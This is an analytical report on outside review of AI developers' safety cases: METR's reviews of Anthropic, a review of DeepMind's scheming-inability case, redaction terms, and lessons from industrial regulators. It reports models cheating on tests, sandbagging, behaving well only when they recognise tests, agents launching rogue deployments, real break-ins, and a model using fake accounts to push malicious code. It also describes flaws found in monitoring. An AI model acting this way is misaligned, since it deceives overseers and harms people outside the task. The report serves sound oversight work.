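METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. If all six are technical staff, they make up more than a fifth of the technical staff METR lists.

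This kind of access reduces the operator's control over what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who gets only a finished risk report learns about a failed test only if the developer mentions it. One who can search internal records and talk informally with engineers may find the failure without knowing to ask about it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the reviewers' on-site access, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can make its reviewers leave.

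### From veto to redaction

The terms of publication changed at about the same time:

| Review | What the reviewer saw | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave silently |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part |
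| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, 5 November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, which METR may disclose |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Redact confidential information, and decide whether to confirm what staff said |

The October review dealt with Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced the new arrangements. Anthropic had the power to veto the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

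A company's veto over publication can influence a review even if the company never uses it. Reviewers know the company may block a review it dislikes, so they have a reason to soften what they write. Readers also see only the published reviews and can't tell how many were blocked.

Under the newer terms, Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions. It described the permitted categories as narrow and fixed in advance, including customers' data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built (quoted in a Ukrainian news report, Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access"). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing the redacted information. But Anthropic decides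 what falls into these categories, EconoTimes reported.

METR had published its own approach the day before Anthropic's announcement. That approach allows METR to disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR soon used this right. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. On the hypothetical platform, a reviewer under these terms could announce that the fire wall was strong enough and that this conclusion rested mainly on a furnace test, but could not publish the temperature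 at which the wall failed.

METR also described Anthropic's right more broadly than Anthropic had, as a right to redact "any non-public information". The November assessment may have run on different terms from those Anthropic announced, or the narrow categories may be broad in practice. The difference matters a good deal because almost everything of interest inside an AI company is non-public.

Anthropic redacted nothing in October but a great deal in November, under the new terms, because the November team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. The October reviewers had seen only the risk report. Deeper access will usually lead to more redactions, so although the reviewer learns more, other people can check less of the reviewer's reasoning.

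OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a more restrictive term, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest misunderstandings, but a company is unlikely to confirm the kind of warning that workers at Goliat and TEPCO gave regulators.

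METR's part of the agreement covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and METR chooses what to investigate within that run. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, made in an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

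### Is METR a real check?

Gyges thinks METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The critique appeared in September, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators but a month before it announced the terms.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges uses this disclosure to question METR's independence, arguing that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

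Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits that this can't be proved.

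METR responds to some of this on its website. It has a conflict of interest policy, promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, and refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It uses its free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so it would be hard for METR to do without tokens altogether, but it could now afford to pay for at least some of them.

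METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its policy is. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published that second view. Still, METR's account of the pilot shows that working relationships affect its smaller decisions, and disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it.

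METR can judge one argument in a risk report without watching everything Anthropic does, though Gyges is right that METR's staff of about 35 can't supervise a company of thousands. METR has people who understand frontier models, but few of them, and several developers want their time. California's refinery inspectors had nearly the opposite problem, as they were shorter of expertise than of time.

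The hardest objection to answer is that METR lacks authority. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this. METR's only sanction is publicity, which has some force when customers, investors and legislators are paying attention. Withdrawing access from a critical evaluator would also embarrass Anthropic. But METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model the way Norway's regulator delayed Goliat's restart.

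Government reviewers also have conflicts of interest. Onwurah also complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

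Outside evaluators learn a lot from the developer's employees, so it matters what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three employees broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that their dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

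The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts may overlap. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator, particularly if the company hasn't made clear what the evaluator may know. The public evidence doesn't settle whether that happened here. Whichever account is closer to the truth, an OpenAI engineer who remembers the dismissals will probably hesitate to mention a worry to METR. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR five weeks later, and a written agreement at least gives staff a better idea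 of what they may share.

### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. Anthropic refused a week later. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

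Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger than White's. White's reason justifies keeping the evidence from Anthropic's competitors, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, and secrets that speed up AI research could do harm if they got out. MPs would also need technical advisers to make sense of the evidence.

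*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes another drawback of keeping the evidence secret. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors, by contrast, can apply accepted standards to private records, and outsiders who know those standards have some idea of what an auditor's signature means. METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

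## What have outside reviews of AI developers' cases found?

Nobody has settled how to review a safety argument about a frontier AI model, so the first reviewers worked out their own methods. METR reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed every time that the risk was low, but became much less satisfied with how Anthropic supported that conclusion. A separate team examined a safety case from Google DeepMind and found important gaps.

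### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and what is going on around it.
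2. DeepMind's tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both steps hold, the conclusion follows. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenged both. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months altogether. The reviewers knew about system safety, AI governance and machine learning, but some had never worked on a safety case. They had no private evidence. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

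The team members first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns, so that they wouldn't just adopt each other's. They then worked out what the case covered, modelled the system, and looked for ways it could cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, searched every step for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. Throughout, the team tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias.

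The reviewers found the scope of DeepMind's safety case unclear. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had only meant it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had also limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees.

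The first step of DeepMind's argument relied on a comparison with human staff. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. Barrett and colleagues offered two counter-examples:

- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses in Britain alone were $2 billion or more.
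- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both cases the damage was done before anyone could stop it, so stealth wasn't needed. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But one good counterexample is enough to refute DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

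The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the two abilities in real use. They tried to judge the strength of this support formally by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. This helped them think, but the answers were too subjective to be directly useful, so they published no numbers.

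They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify deployment:

- **The tests.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and its stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested. A deployed model might also have tools and accumulated information that the tested one lacked.
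- **Human oversight.** DeepMind had not specified what its oversight consisted of. AI systems work faster than employees, can produce more than people can check, and may make the same mistake in many places at once. The people checking them get tired and come to trust the machine.
- **The organisation.** DeepMind offered evidence about the model but not about how the company builds and manages its models. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices expect both.

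Sandbagging is a particular problem for this argument because a model that sandbags could fool both sets of tests at once. DeepMind needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, which provides a useful safety margin if the tests' errors are independent. For example, if the stealth tests and the situational awareness tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, independent errors would make both fail together 1% of the time. Sandbagging could raise that chance to as much as 10%.

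Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not established that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, but they did not show that it could. They were strict in holding what may have been a research paper to the standard for a deployment decision. Some of the documents they found missing may exist inside DeepMind. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and thought its shortcomings were typical of the field.

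The reviewers thought that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material, as NOPSEMA wants its assessors to do with a poor submission. Instead they spent part of their four months reconstructing that material. Their review came out about ten months after DeepMind's June 2025 description of the model, too late to influence the release.

### October 2025: one wrong answer

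Anthropic's first case of this kind was a practice run for possible later obligations. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. They considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. They argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

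According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team reviewed Anthropic's case between 20 August and 26 October. The team read the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic review and samples from earlier tests. It gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm and asked for more detail on five subjects.

One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

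METR could not have discovered this from outside. It found out because Anthropic investigated METR's question honestly and admitted the mistake. To guard against less honest answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist responses. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one and had found no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

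METR fully agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it assessed and mostly agreed with the other two. Anthropic's revisions reduced the number of significant problems from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. METR's main remaining concern was that a model might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in words, so people monitoring its written reasoning would see no sign of them. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

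### March 2026: more doubts about the reasoning

METR received the next case, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February and submitted its finished review to Anthropic three weeks later, on 4 March. Barrett and colleagues list five authors for the review. Full-time work by all five would have come to about three and a half person-months, but they probably spent much less.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR fully agreed with ten of 15 claims, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven, compared with three of 16 in October.

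The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, in which case its good behaviour in them would prove little. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. While measuring the abilities of Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR had not checked both models in the same way.

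Anthropic's answers resolved some doubts and raised others. For example, Anthropic told METR that there were flaws in an experiment that tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained uncaught errors. This was sensible, since errors often occur together.

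Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended its review of the original, which lets readers see the case as it was before METR helped improve it.

### May 2026: the survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also considered whether AI that can do research by itself might cause a catastrophe. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and that the risk was therefore very low. Most of its tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished capable models from very capable ones, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

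The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". At first, 11 people chose it, three thought replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given higher answers. Four changed their answers to the lowest one. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no".

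The miscount was not the worst problem. METR spent about seven weeks on the review, from 6 March to 27 April, and had the survey questions, a summary of the follow-ups and other internal evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out several reasons why the survey could not support a claim of very low risk:

- An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer. Anthropic could not tell from the survey whether its staff thought the danger was remote or nearly as likely as not.
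- Anthropic followed up only the higher answers. If some of the 11 who gave the lowest answer had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.
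- From its own earlier experiments, METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the lowest answer without any follow-up, up to 17% of all staff might still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). In fact, five of the 16 (31%) disagreed at first.

Even a better survey would have left part of the argument unsupported, because AI could speed up progress enough to be dangerous without fully automating research. For example, AI might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the research direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields.

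METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone in the follow-ups, though it had seen only summaries. But it concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

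METR's verdict did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model.

### METR makes its own case

Also in May 2026, METR published the Frontier Risk Report from its pilot with four companies. For this report, METR wrote its own argument instead of judging a developer's, using its own tests and information from the companies. It asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

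METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive strong security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop over the following months.

This finding is consistent with METR's agreement in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because a small rogue deployment is not a catastrophe. But the finding is more useful for planning safeguards. Reviewers checking a developer's list of dangers tend not to look beyond it, whereas METR could choose its own question.

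At about the same time, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring of AI agents. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's next risk report, the employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Three weeks is about 0.7 person-months, less than a fifth of the time Barrett's team spent on DeepMind's published argument. An attacker with access can apparently find specific faults with fairly little work, although this kind of work doesn't show how the faults affect the overall risk.

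### October 2026: how "low" can be right and the report inadequate

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes up more than 60 pages and has eight main claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

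Three METR staff reviewed this part of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These judgements are consistent because the reviewers agreed mainly on the ground that the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous goals, to be able to act on them secretly, and to get past the safeguards. A reviewer might be very unsure about the goals and the safeguards, and allow a 50% chance of trouble with each. If the reviewer is confident that the chance of sufficient ability is no more than 1%, the overall risk is still small:

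0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25%

If a later model had a 40% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changed, the risk would rise to 10%. Anthropic is trying to improve its models, and a "low" rating that depends on weak abilities therefore stops being valid as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic would report low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a report of low risk should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%.

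After reading the internal report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents behind the higher rating all happened in an area where Anthropic monitored only a 0.2% sample. At that rate, it had about a 1 in 500 chance of picking up any one incident.

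### November 2026: eleven weeks inside

METR's November work involved far more contact. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a little over six person-months. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

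The team reviewed the part of the August report that dealt with automated research and independently estimated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

Reading the private version mattered for the first job. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

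That helps explain why METR could agree that the risk was low and still think it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers needed to see the private report to notice the difference between the public and private wording, but they didn't need to spend 11 weeks at Anthropic.

For the second job, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate came partly from a score that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. In the main analysis, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4.

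METR judged, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and progress has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is far more than a doubling, which is a good reason to be wary of the kind of survey Anthropic had relied on in February.

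METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

METR wrote that Anthropic's redactions covered most of the strongest evidence, and that some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous about the doubling.

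### Did more time or more access find more?

| Review | Time | Private evidence | Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | About 4 person-months | None | Not established | Important gaps |
| METR, October 2025 | Small team, about 10 weeks | Full report, written answers, one interview | Agreed | Significant problems with 3 of 16 claims |
| METR, March 2026 | Five authors, 3 weeks | Full report, answers to more than 24 questions | Agreed | Significant problems with 7 of 15 claims |
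| METR, May 2026 | Small team, about 7 weeks | Survey questions, internal summaries | Agreed | Inadequate |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Three authors, "relatively lightweight" | Full report only | Agreed | Far from adequate |
| METR, November 2026 | About 6 person-months, partly on its own estimate | Full report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed | Models may have crossed a warning threshold |

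Access to the developer seems to have mattered more than time spent on the review. Barrett's team spent longer on their review than METR's five authors can have spent in March, but their objections concerned definitions, logic and missing material, problems a careful reader can find in a published paper. Only reviewers who could question Anthropic learned that it had been wrong about its training, miscounted a survey answer and run a flawed experiment. The comparison is rough, because the teams reviewed different cases and Barrett's team may have had a weaker one.

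Those corrections also depended on Anthropic's candour. Each time, METR asked a good question and Anthropic gave an answer that made its own report look worse. A developer that lied consistently would have looked better, and METR, with one interview in October 2025, had little chance of detecting the lies.

Preparing for an outside review can lead a developer to find problems it had missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

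More access doesn't help with subjects that nobody reviews. METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked relevant expertise in such fields. The Next Web considers a disclosure about those weapons the most serious in the August report. Anthropic itself reported that for 11 months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. This gap existed during METR's first two reviews and most of the third.

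### Verdicts that relied on outside evidence

In four of its five reviews, METR used evidence from outside Anthropic's written case. In October 2025, its experience with earlier models eased one of its doubts. In March 2026, it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. In May, the outside evidence probably changed its verdict, and in November 2026 it had a large amount of internal data. Only the lightweight October 2026 review relied solely on the report.

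METR was right to use everything it knew, including the public's experience with the model. But a regulator approving or blocking a release must decide before the public has used the model. In May, it would have had only METR's tests and an inadequate report.

A few weeks without a major incident are even weaker evidence about rare disasters than the Nimrod's 30 years of service were. A model with a 10% chance of causing a major incident each year would have a 99% chance of causing none in its first four weeks. Public use is better evidence about what a model can do, because many people try to get as much out of it as they can. METR relied on it partly as evidence of capability.

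An incident can also go unnoticed. The fourth break-in that Anthropic found happened in January 2026, during a private test of an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR wrote that Opus 4.6 had been in public use without major incidents. That may have been accurate, but the statement would probably have been less reassuring if METR had known about the break-in.

### What government institutes have published

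No government AI institute appears to have published a review of a developer's safety case. The closest is a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on its own test of Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models in Anthropic's August risk report.

The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet, as was its standard practice at the time. The model ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one instance in which it used fake accounts to press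 a real software developer to approve malicious code.

The institute discovered this by running the model itself, without relying on Anthropic's account of the model's behavior. But the institute's own precautions were poor, and it has since stopped giving models internet access in such tests.

In October the institute and Anthropic each published a further investigation. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations were better training and greater awareness of being tested. If the newer models behaved well only because they recognised the test, their results are weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

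## What narrows the gap, and which measures would work for AI?

METR found some of Anthropic's worst errors by asking good questions and getting honest answers, but no law required Anthropic to answer. The older industries have developed several ways for a small reviewer to depend less on the operator's help. Some would work for AI almost unchanged, while others rely on facts about oil platforms that don't hold for AI models.

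### Charging the operator

HSE, ONR and NOPSEMA recover much of their spending from the companies they regulate. NOPSEMA's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2024) budgets A$26 million for workplace safety in 2024–25. That pays for about 61 full-time specialists and their share of the agency's lawyers, offices and administration. These specialists assess safety cases, carry out inspections and investigate accidents.

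NOPSEMA charges in several ways:

| Charge | Amount | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case levy for a fixed platform | A$255,700 a year per operator, plus A$52,650 times the platform's complexity rating | Acceptance of the case, then each year it stays in force |
| Well activity levy | A$52,650 | Submission of a new well plan or five-yearly revision |
| Offshore project proposal fee | Staff hours at set rates, plus any outside experts | Assessment of the proposal |
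| Safety investigation levy | Costs above A$30,000 | An investigation of certain incidents |

If the hypothetical platform had a complexity rating of 5, its operator would pay about A$519,000 a year. Companies don't seem to mind much. When NOPSEMA proposed raising its levies by 13% in 2024, no levy-paying company came to the briefing.

NOPSEMA earns the safety case levy on a new platform only if it accepts the case, which gives it a small financial reason to approve it. The effect is probably weak, since NOPSEMA still refuses more than one case in six, but a new regulator could avoid this incentive by charging when the operator submits the case.

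None of the main reviewers of frontier AI charges developers a levy, though developers could easily afford one. Suppose an AI regulator employed 60 reviewers at $700,000 each, including overheads, and divided the bill equally between five developers. Each would pay $8.4 million a year, or about 0.6% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic would spend on staff under the assumptions used earlier.

The levy would have to be compulsory, because a developer could stop paying a voluntary one after a bad review. The regulator would also need permission to spend the money on competitive salaries. NOPSEMA has to keep its pay in line with public service policy, however much it collects.

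### Verifiers whom the operator pays

Offshore operators also pay independent engineers to check their work. In Australia, validators give an opinion on whether a new facility's design meets suitable standards. In Britain, verifiers examine safety-critical equipment throughout a platform's life. The regulator gets a lot of expert work without hiring anyone, though it has to make sure the experts are competent and independent.

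Verifiers have a mixed record. British operators were already required to use them when HSE's inspection campaign of 2004 to 2007 found a lot of decay offshore. Either the verifiers missed the decay, or they reported it and the operators didn't act.

Verifiers also have a financial reason not to report faults. Suppose a verifier earns £200,000 a year from an operator and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If reporting a serious fault creates a 30% chance of losing the contract, reporting it costs the verifier about £600,000 in expected income. If a verifier that stays silent has only a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed £12 million to make reporting the better financial choice.

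A regulator can remove most of this temptation by choosing the verifier itself and making the operator pay. This doesn't guarantee good work. QinetiQ was advising the Ministry of Defence, so it didn't need to please BAE, but it still signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

AI developers have begun to use outside specialists in a similar way. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy. They could fill gaps in METR's expertise, such as biological weapons. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That is a good rule, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

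### Inspectors who move in

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. A resident inspector sees the plant on ordinary days and can hear about a problem before anyone writes it down. Inspectors may come to side with the people they work beside, so the commission moves them to other plants after several years. Japan also stationed inspectors at its nuclear plants, including Fukushima Daiichi, but its regulators still came to depend on TEPCO's expertise.

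Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the embedded METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Сизов. This should help METR find problems it wouldn't know to ask about. It will also create friendships, and METR's staff already had social ties to people at AI companies.

Evaluators may also be tempted by jobs at the companies they assess. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which was a reasonable response. A firmer rule would bar evaluators from joining a company for two years after assessing it, though fewer people would then want to be evaluators. Norway has a similar rule for new regulators, who can't supervise a former employer for two years.

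Embedded reviewers also need the power to insist on finishing a check, as a resident nuclear inspector can. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

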